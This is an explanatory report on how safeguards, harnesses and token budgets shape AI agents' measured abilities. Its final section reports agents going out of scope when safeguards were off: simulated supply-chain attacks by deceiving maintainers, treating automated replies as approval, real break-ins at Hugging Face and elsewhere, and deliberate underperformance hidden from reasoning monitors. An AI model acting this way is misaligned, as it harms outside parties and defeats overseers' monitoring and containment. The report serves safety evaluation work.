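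Programmers had full access to Fable's ordinary coding ability in early June, then no access for more than two weeks, and somewhat less access in July than in early June. These changes in access are not evidence about the model's underlying ability.

### Fewer blocks from August onwards

Anthropic cut biology blocks by about 85% in the August update by rewriting its rules for which biology questions are safe, making new training data from them and retraining the classifier. Questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology now mostly reach Fable. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecule design still go to another model, so Fable remains unsuitable for professional drug development.

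By then, the substitute model for biology requests was Opus 5, which is newer than the one used at launch. This change can help a virologist even if the classifier blocks just as many questions as before, because it raises b in the formula without changing f.

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released on 1 September, are two forms of a new model and again share one set of weights. Anthropic says in *Made with Fable 5.1* that Claude Code users can expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards. This is partly because detection improved and partly because Anthropic changed its rules to let Fable look for flaws in source code, which defenders usually have. Fable is still not allowed to write code that exploits flaws or to look for them in compiled programs, where attackers more often have to search.

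The new model also provides a rare direct comparison between the two forms. Terminal-Bench 4.0 consists of 66 difficult computing tasks, many of them related to science. Anthropic tested both forms with the same software and the maximum amount of reasoning:

| Model | Terminal-Bench 4.0 score |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 60.9% |
| Fable 5.1 | 55.8% |
| Opus 5 | 52.3% |

Mythos and Fable have identical weights, so the five-point difference between them cannot reflect a difference in ability. The difference is about twice its standard error, which makes chance a possible but unlikely explanation. The safeguards probably lowered Fable's score, even on a general computing test. That score includes the work of the Opus models that took over blocked tasks, and it is still higher than Opus 5's, so the loss was smaller than it would have been if every task had gone to the weaker model.

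Part of Fable 5.1's improvement over Fable 5 on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, may come from a difference in scoring rather than a better model. Fable 5 scored 17.1% and Fable 5.1 scored 31.4%. According to Anthropic, Fable 5 received zero on every task in which its safeguards intervened, whereas an Opus model finished such tasks for Fable 5.1. Anthropic does not say how many tasks this affected.

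In about 720 automated investigations of each form, Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 behaved slightly worse on several measures when it could fall back to older models, because those models were less well aligned. The older models were also less capable of giving dangerous help, so the fallback lowers the most serious risk while slightly increasing less dangerous kinds of bad behaviour.

### Who gets Mythos

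Anthropic has widened access to Mythos in stages. The first users were partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that defend important software. By September, Anthropic had worked with the US government to enrol the first participants in its Life Sciences Verification Program for biologists. It also planned to add Mythos to a separate programme for security professionals. At that point, only a set of US organisations had access to Mythos 5.1.

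Vetting users may separate useful from harmful requests better than reading the requests alone, because a vaccine researcher and an attacker can ask the same question. But it also makes what a scientist can do with the model depend partly on nationality, employer and place in the queue. A small university laboratory with an urgent question may have to settle for Opus, even if its work is harmless.

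Anthropic also offers some of Mythos's ability without direct access to the model. Claude Security, which runs on Mythos 5.1, scans a company's code for flaws and suggests repairs for people to review. It is available to all customers of Claude Enterprise, Anthropic's plan for large organisations. These customers can use it to find flaws but cannot ask it to write an attack.

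## How tools, time and computing budgets change what the same model achieves

Every agent runs inside other software, as Mythos 5.1 does in Claude Security. The design of that software can greatly change the agent's results, even when the design has nothing to do with safety.

### What a harness supplies

The simplest harnesses carry out the action a model chooses, return the result and prompt the model for the next one. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, uses ReAct as one of its harnesses, and it does little more than this. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) also describes a more elaborate harness called Triframe. Before each action, one subagent suggests a strategy, several others propose actions, and a third group compares the proposals. Triframe then carries out the highest-rated one.

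A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so on a long task the harness has to drop the oldest messages or replace them with a summary (called compaction). The harness may also repeat failed requests or let the model start again after a mistake.

A model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token, so it can apply more computation to a problem by writing more tokens. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that an agent can use extra tokens to take further steps in the task or to plan and check its work. One long attempt gives the agent room to find and fix mistakes, while several shorter attempts raise the chance that at least one succeeds.

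### What tools and prompting seemed to be worth in 2023

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, compared such improvements by converting them into training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model. If a model trained with compute C and given a tool performs as well as a model trained with compute C′ and no tool, then

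compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

Toolformer, a small model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on tests of mathematics and factual knowledge. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so tool use improved performance more than a 20-fold increase in training compute would have. Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues reviewed, including better prompts and extra training on selected data, helped more than a fivefold increase would have. Any extra training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

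Davidson and colleagues took these figures from other researchers' published results and were not highly confident in any single estimate. Many of the gains applied to only one kind of task, whereas more training compute tends to improve a model generally.

Direct measurement soon showed more modest gains. METR (2024) tested versions of GPT-4 on 195 agent tasks. With the same simple harness, GPT-4 succeeded on 5% of them before OpenAI's post-training and 30% after it. METR then gave the post-trained version better tools, better prompts and a second model that chose the best of eight possible actions at each step. Success rose to 38%, a gain small enough to be due to chance. Two open-source harnesses did noticeably worse than METR's simple one with the same model, so it was apparently easier to worsen a well-trained model's results with a poor harness than to improve them much with a good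 one.

### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. The score depends on how few actions a model needs compared with people. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on these games with two harnesses. The Standard harness works the same way for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compact long conversations.

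ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives best scores of 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. Those two scores come from different effort settings, so the full results make a fairer comparison:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
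| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Switching from the Standard harness to the Provider Adapter added 36 points at maximum effort and 80 at low effort. Effort mattered a lot with the Standard harness but hardly at all with the Provider Adapter. On the Standard harness, the model did worse at low effort than with its reasoning switched off, possibly because without reasoning it does more of its working in the visible notes, which that harness keeps. The Provider Adapter runs also cost less at every setting, about $17,300 instead of $26,100 at maximum effort.

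OpenAI had already investigated why its models did badly on these games. According to its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and compacting the history raised the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games, while using about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra support this explanation.

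The two settings let the model keep what it has already worked out but give it no information about the games, so the higher score is good evidence of what Astra's network can do. ARC Prize still has reason to use the Standard harness, because a shared interface lets it compare models from different companies. Mixing scores from the two harnesses causes confusion. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many articles, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness.

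### How much the harness usually matters

Most changes of harness make less difference than this one. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on 6,627 tasks from 54 benchmarks. They tested each model in a harness shared by all eight and in one made by its own developer. After adjusting for benchmark difficulty, the gap between the best and worst models was 5.2 times the gap between the best and worst harnesses.

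METR found that specialised harnesses made little difference. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code and GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex, and neither clearly did better than the same model in METR's own general harnesses. METR points out that people mostly use these products interactively, whereas its tests leave the agent to work alone. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering further help, although no user was present.

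Other comparisons show much larger effects. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites tests in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of a set of programming problems with the SWE-Agent harness but 34% with a generalist one. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) examined the public leaderboard of SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix real software bugs. Scores for the same model with different harnesses had a median range of 15.6 points, compared with 5.4 points for repeat entries with the same model and harness, so chance and later revisions to the harness explain only part of the variation. The leaderboard is not a controlled experiment, because some teams put more work into their entries than others.

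These results are consistent if most competent harnesses perform about equally well but a badly matched one lowers performance substantially. An average over 54 benchmarks would also hide a large effect on a few of them.

### Why short budgets cut off long tasks

In 2024, METR's agents had stopped improving by the time they had used 500,000 tokens on a task. More recent models can make use of far more, at least in cybersecurity. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of points:

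success rate ≈ a + b · log₂(tokens)

AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. The token budget doubles about 4.6 times over that range, so each doubling would add five to six percentage points. In AISI's tests, agents solved about 8% of the tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

Longer tasks need larger token budgets, so a fixed limit stops the longest tasks first. AISI compared the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve each task with the time a skilled person would need. In cybersecurity and software engineering, a task that would take a person ten times as long needed roughly five to ten times as many tokens, though individual tasks varied widely.

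AISI's simulated attack on a company network, The Last Ones, shows how a model's results can depend on its token budget. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model that AISI tested finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that, with 100 million tokens, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps and finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. It was still making progress when the tokens ran out, so these results may understate what it could do.

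The token budget also changes estimates of how fast AI is improving. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human would take, that the model completes 80% of the time. For the best recent models on AISI's narrower cybersecurity tasks, this was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. Newer models gain more from extra tokens, so the trend in time horizons over the past year was about 60% steeper with the larger budget. AISI still uses the smaller limit for some comparisons because, without it, the models succeed too often to calculate a time horizon.

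More tokens do not help on every task. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code. They may not help much even then, since Opus 4.5's time horizon on software tasks barely changed when METR gave it four times as many tokens in Claude Code.

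More reasoning can also make results worse. Anthropic corrected its system card for Fable 5 to state that the model did best on Vending-Bench, a simulated business, at high effort rather than maximum effort. The Decoder's *Anthropic claims its new Claude Opus 5 delivers near Fable 5 performance* reports that Opus 5 scored slightly lower on two benchmarks at maximum effort than at the next setting down, even though maximum effort cost more. Anthropic's *Migration guide* recommends testing the maximum setting on the most demanding work but warns that the gains may diminish.

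### A fixed budget on unsolved mathematics

FrontierMath Erdős is a set of 68 problems posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. The research organisation Epoch AI gave each of five models one attempt at each problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Astra solved two and the other four models solved none.

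An accident in that run shows the effect of the budget. Astra had no published price yet, so Epoch charged its tokens at a cheaper model's price, and its failed attempts actually cost about $550. Adamczewski and Bloom report in *FrontierMath Erdős* that Astra solved a third problem in the same run at a true cost of $405, but they did not count it because it was over the $300 limit. The same attempts therefore score 3% with the $300 limit and 4% with the larger one. This only approximates the result of a planned test, because Astra saw the wrong remaining budget and may have paced itself differently.

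Epoch made further attempts, and across all of them Astra solved five of the problems. Some of these attempts had larger budgets, but the agent's set-up and the number of tries also varied, so the budget alone may not explain the improvement. But every solution to the three additional problems cost more than $300. Epoch spent over $220,000 on all the attempts, compared with about $20,000 on the benchmark run. Most of the spending produced no solutions. On 56 of the other problems, all 172 completed attempts failed.

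The rules also lowered the scores by requiring models to write their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them. A correct argument earned no credit if the model could not translate it into Lean. Translation can take a huge amount of work. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, its proof took 18 pages, but the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines.

By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved. Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release. These did not follow Epoch's protocol, so they do not show what Astra could have done with more money.

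### Budgets and missing tools as restraints

Rate limits, missing tools and short budgets restrain a model even if the operator only wants to save money. If an operator ended every session after 10 million tokens, someone with a medical question would not notice, but no model AISI tested could have finished The Last Ones in one session. Such a limit would do more to stop long cyberattacks than to stop a user from getting a single dangerous answer.

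Users cannot get past this kind of limit with clever wording, but the limit treats a criminal and a company testing its own network alike. Removing a tool can be equally indiscriminate. An agent that cannot run code can test neither an attack nor a repair, and it probably gains less from extra tokens because it cannot check its work.

A determined user may be able to wait out a rate limit. At 2 million tokens a day, a task that needs 30 million would take 15 days, provided the agent could save its work and continue. The results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that losing its earlier reasoning could be a serious handicap. Cost is a weaker barrier, since AISI's runs of up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60.

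Someone who steals the weights can choose the harness and the budget, and can escape these limits without further training if they have enough hardware to run the model. Davidson and colleagues warned that a wide range of people could cheaply improve a finished model. METR recommends a safety margin in tests of dangerous abilities, partly because outsiders might improve a stolen model. A developer worried about theft should therefore test the model with the tools and budget a thief could afford, even if the developer's own product allows much less.

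### Whether a model's capability has a single value

If Astra can score anywhere from 17.5% to 99.9% on the same games, one could object that "the capability of the model" has no definite value. For a single number, this is right. A score depends on the weights θ, the harness H and the budget B, so a full description would be a function:

S(θ, H, B)

AISI proposes reporting how the score changes with the budget, which gives a curve for each harness. If the curve is still rising when the test ends, the last score is only a lower limit on what the model can do. If it has flattened, a larger budget would probably not help much with that harness, though a different harness might. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* already plots results for the same model at several reasoning levels and labels the harness.

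Harding and Sharadin's definition of capability requires reliable success under at least one set of conditions, so a risk assessor can treat the best result from any reasonable harness and budget as evidence of what the network can do.

The ranking of models can change with the harness, which makes them harder to compare. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how closely different harnesses agreed when ranking the same models. Agreement was 0.85 on the CORE-Bench Hard benchmark but only 0.15 on OnlineMind2Web, though the second estimate is very uncertain. The paper recommends using several harnesses when the aim is to evaluate the models themselves. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* instead favours comparing models on one fixed harness. This is cheaper and easier to repeat, but if the harness happens to suit one model better, that advantage will look like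 a difference in ability.

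## What agents did when outer safeguards were off or failed

If an operator switches off an agent's classifiers, sandbox and budget limits, or the agent gets past them, its training is the only restraint left. Refusal is of limited use in security work, because the people who set the task want the agent to attack something. It matters more that the agent keeps to scope, attacking only the systems it has permission to attack.

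Staying in scope is a propensity, so a model may be able to attack an outside system and still never do it. Few models seem that dependable. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model AISI tested on its cybersecurity evaluations tried to cheat at least sometimes. AISI defines cheating as taking an out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited action to reach the task's goal. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of tests.

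### GPT-6 Astra with its classifiers off

AISI then designed a test based on real cases in which agents had attacked open-source software projects. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI gave the model difficult security exercises, told it that earlier attempts had failed, and let it find what looked like a working internet connection. AISI also switched off the classifiers that normally block such attacks. Other language models simulated the results of Astra's commands, so it could not reach any real system.

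In some runs, Astra went outside the exercise and carried out a supply-chain attack, which means corrupting software that other people rely on. It did this by deceiving the simulated developers who maintained the software. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to*, Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none.

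As in Harding and Sharadin's formula for success, these figures combine willingness with skill. If two models each start an attack in 30% of runs, one that finishes a fifth of its attacks would score 6%, while one that finishes nearly all of them would score almost 30%. GPT-5.5's zero could therefore mean that it kept to scope or that it lacked the skill to complete an attack. But AISI also found that Astra engaged in unsanctioned attack activity of various kinds more often than the two older models, so greater skill probably doesn't fully explain the difference in scores.

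OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published 25 days before AISI's account, gives a lower figure for Astra, with attacks in 60 of 499 runs (12%). The two figures may count different things or cover different versions of the test, so the comparison between models is more informative than either percentage alone.

The 60 attacks came from runs in which the instructions did not specify whether the internet was in scope. When AISI ruled it out more explicitly, Astra attacked in only 2 of 500 runs. Most of the attacks therefore depended on how Astra interpreted this omission. In a subset of runs that were especially likely to lead it out of scope, Astra always considered the scope in its reasoning and often went ahead anyway. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reports that Astra justified attacks by claiming they were harmless or that nothing prohibited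 them.

Clear instructions are an easy way to restrain an agent, but no operator can list every system it should leave alone. A rate of 2 in 500 also makes an attack likely over many tasks. If an agent had an independent 0.4% chance of attacking something on each of 1,000 similar tasks, the chance of at least one attack would be 98%.

Astra asked for permission first in 81% of cases, according to the system card, while GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. Nobody was there to answer, and an automated reply told Astra to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The system card gives a rate of 27% for going ahead after only automated messages.

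The reply was ambiguous. An employee given the same answer by a manager might think they had some discretion, but hardly enough to deceive strangers and sabotage their software. Asking for permission restrains an agent only if someone can refuse and the agent waits for an answer. An operator who leaves agents running overnight could set the automatic reply to "no".

AISI's main doubt about its results is that Astra often suspected it was in a simulation and sometimes correctly pointed out flaws in it. If Astra attacked only when it had correctly concluded that its targets were not real, the results would be much weaker evidence of how it behaves outside the test. AISI was still running experiments on this when OpenAI published the system card. Even so, a model that holds back only when it believes the consequences are real can do harm if it mistakes a real environment for a simulation. In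 earlier incidents, models from other developers wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before going out of scope.

### OpenAI's tests of keeping to scope

OpenAI found the opposite difference between Astra and Sol. Its system card reports these rates of unwanted behaviour:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tries to get around a second model's decision to block an action | 5% | 0% |
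| Looks for another way to do a task after a warning or access barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Attacks an off-limits part of the test system when the assigned problem is very hard | 55.4% | 0% |
| Causes an unintended outcome in workplace tasks, without rules on when to ask the user | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Causes an unintended outcome in workplace tasks, with those rules | 8.0% | 3.0% |

OpenAI ran the first three tests without its outer safeguards, so they show the restraint each model had learned in training. It created the first two only after it had finished training Astra. For the third, it took some of the hardest problems from ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, and planted a second copy of the answer in a part of the system that the model had no permission to attack. Astra never tried to get the planted copy, and it solved the assigned problem in 1.3% of runs. OpenAI had not trained Astra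 on such traps, but had penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks.

One possible reason for the conflict with AISI's results is that Astra learned to leave the machinery of a test alone but did not apply that lesson to outside software. Suspicion of being tested could also contribute, because it gives a model a reason to avoid a planted answer but less reason to avoid attacking an internet it thinks is fake.

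Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra's reasoning mentioned being under evaluation in 41.1% of samples at one of its higher effort settings. Apollo therefore did not consider Astra's low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence about its alignment.

OpenAI has better evidence from ordinary programming work. It took 54,218 real tasks from its own staff, replayed each up to the last step, and let both models continue in a simulated workspace. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. The difference remained when OpenAI left out cases where either model mentioned being in a test. Astra seems to keep to its limits better in everyday work, although it was flagged more often than Sol for searching for passwords and other credentials. AISI's result could still hold for hard hacking exercises with a tempting way out, since few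 of OpenAI's tasks were of that kind.

In the workplace results, an outer instruction made less difference when the model already showed restraint. Telling the agents when to ask for approval cut Sol's rate of unintended outcomes by more than half but barely changed Astra's, because Astra already avoided most of these mistakes without the instruction.

### Which restraint failed in the incidents of 2026

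On 11 July, OpenAI's agents broke into the model-hosting site Hugging Face. They were working on ExploitGym and went looking for its solutions, which they found in one of Hugging Face's databases. DeepLearning.AI's *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the agents as GPT-5.6 Sol and at least one unreleased model. OpenAI says Astra was not involved.

OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse requests so that it could measure how much damage they could do. Their remaining restraint did not keep them within the scope of their task. Forrester, a consultancy, points out that OpenAI relied on the sandbox to make up for the weaker refusals. But the sandbox had one route to the internet, through a service that fetched software packages, and the models found a flaw in that service.

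Monitoring also failed to stop the attack. Hugging Face itself shut the agents out after two days and disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI confirmed that the agents were its own. Scientific American reports that OpenAI discovered this "after investigating".

OpenAI had also turned off the safeguards that protect its public products. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) quotes the company as believing, based on later testing, that those safeguards would have prevented the incident. That may well be true, but a test of maximum ability has to run without them. According to Axios, guardrails on leading American models hindered Hugging Face's analysis of the attack, so it used GLM 5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, instead.

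Anthropic disclosed its own incident later in July. A misconfigured third-party testing environment was left connected to the internet, and Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. The containment had already failed, so the models did not need to escape it, and their own restraint then failed to keep them within the exercise. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) dates the misconfigured evaluations back to April, so monitoring apparently missed some of this for months.

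AISI then reported an incident in its own tests. It had turned off the classifiers and turned on internet access so that agents could download tools, as human attackers do. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the limits of the test. GPT-5.6 Sol took two of these actions, both in one of its 35 runs. Claude Mythos 5 took the other 17, apparently across nine of its 43 runs.

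The main failure here was in the models' own restraint, since AISI had opened the connection on purpose. The instructions were not perfectly clear, though, because they named the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not, but did not tell them to avoid the internet. AISI was also unsure when the agents understood that their actions were real, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Monitoring limited the harm but did not prevent it. AISI ended every run within an hour of the alert, and has since been adding monitoring that can stop an out-of-scope action as it happens, SecurityBrief UK reports. In October, AISI published a follow-up on why Mythos had pursued its attack, which AISI classed as an alignment failure.

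In September, Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal and accessed non-public files. The agent's own restraint failed to prevent this, though other safeguards may have failed too.

OpenAI shelved the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed by Reuters. OpenAI therefore found the failure in the model's own restraint before the public depended on it.

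OpenAI also paused some training after the Hugging Face incident, including training related to Astra, while it strengthened isolation, monitoring and alignment controls. It requires every internal use of Astra with tools to run under monitoring that can alert a person to stop the work. OpenAI paused any work that did not meet the new rules until the work complied. These pauses reduced the risk of another escape without making any existing model less capable.

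### Zero Energy

In December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, it had no planted route to the goal. AISI spent five months building it and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

AISI told the agents to gain administrator access to the part of the network that held the company's research, but gave them no hints.

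| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

A twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated technical fault. Twelve successes in a row do not prove that a model never fails, since a model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed twelve times in a row about one time in 20. But luck cannot plausibly explain why both Astra models always succeeded and Sol never did.

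A setup error made the test easier by giving the agents more access to internal systems than AISI intended, though still no login details. AISI described this as starting from "a position of assumed compromise", according to Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The result is therefore evidence that the models can take over a network from inside, but much weaker evidence that they could have broken in. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately.

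In some respects, the network was also easier to attack than many real ones. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* reports that the network had automated defences but no security team to respond, and that AISI had turned off one of Windows' protections for technical reasons. Real companies usually rely on cloud services, which Zero Energy lacked. However, AISI thinks a better harness, a larger budget or a human guide could improve the models' results.

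AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards in every run, so Zero Energy measures the models' ability but not how much the safeguards would reduce it. To measure that, AISI would need to give the same model the same network and budget with the safeguard classifiers on, and count how often it still succeeded. AISI did keep other restraints in place. It kept the internet off and separately monitored the agents to keep them within the test, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*.

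### What public users of Astra get

Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. OpenAI gives the public a much more restrained system than the one AISI tested.

Some of the added restraint is in the model. In one test set, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to get forbidden security help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI applies a stricter boundary to accounts it considers risky, and the model refuses more of their requests. The rest of the restraint is in the deployment, where classifiers block dangerous requests and OpenAI limits who can use Astra's strongest cyber abilities. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that monitoring for misaligned behaviour covers all public use of Astra with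 tools and takes significant computing power.

Public customers are therefore unlikely to get an agent that behaves as Astra did in AISI's simulation or performs as it did on Zero Energy. But these restraints protect people only while attackers have to use OpenAI's service. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre expects open models to match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027, because they have been trailing the leading models by four to six months. People who download such a model can run it without classifiers or monitoring and train away its refusals.

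### Why greater ability weakens outer restraints

Suppose an agent can cause harm only if it tries to go out of scope, gets through its sandbox and avoids its monitor. The chance of harm on a task is then

P(harm) = P(try) × P(escape | try) × P(avoid detection | try and escape)

A hypothetical model tries to escape its sandbox once in 1,000 tasks. The sandbox stops 99% of attempts, and a monitor catches 90% of the rest in time, so the chance of harm per task is one in a million. A more capable successor tries just as often, but it escapes in 20% of attempts and avoids the monitor in half of those cases. Its chance of harm is one in 10,000, a hundred times higher. Even if the successor tried half as often, its risk would still be 50 times that of the older model.

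A model that never tried to escape its sandbox would have zero escapes, however capable it was. Greater ability makes a sandbox easier to escape but does not in itself give a model a reason to try. A reliable inner restraint can therefore keep working even when a model becomes capable enough to defeat an outer one.

There is some evidence that outer restraints are weakening. An agent that can defeat a hardened company network probably has many of the skills needed to find a gap in a sandbox. The Hugging Face agents had already found such a gap. They included GPT-5.6 Sol, which never got through Zero Energy.

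Monitors that read a model's written reasoning are also becoming less reliable. OpenAI told Astra and Sol to underperform on a test of hazardous knowledge and to hide it. A monitor that read only their reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors but less than 11% of Astra's. Astra is better than Sol at controlling what it writes, and it can do more without writing anything. AISI estimated that, without written reasoning, Astra could solve half of the competition mathematics problems that take a person about 31 minutes, compared with under 4 minutes for Sol.

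Monitors work better when they also read an agent's actions. When OpenAI told Astra to attack the planted answer in ExploitGym, a monitor that saw everything caught every successful attack, since attacks leave a visible trail. Deliberate wrong answers are harder to detect because they can look like honest mistakes, and OpenAI's general monitor for misbehaviour caught almost none of those that either model gave on the hazardous-knowledge test.

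Greater ability can also expose weaknesses in an inner restraint. A stronger agent finds more ways to reach its goal and works on longer tasks, so it meets more situations that its training did not cover. Astra's behaviour when its instructions did not mention the internet may be an example. Inner restraint is also hard to verify. If a model goes out of scope in none of n independent tests, its true rate of doing so could be as high as about 3/n, at the 95% confidence level. After 500 clean runs, that upper bound is about 0.6%, and it applies only to situations like those tested.

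OpenAI regards the model's own alignment as the main protection against misaligned behaviour and monitoring as an additional layer. AISI wants the containment in its tests to hold even if a model probes it. AISI's approach is safer for tests of dangerous abilities, because testers deliberately turn off several other restraints.
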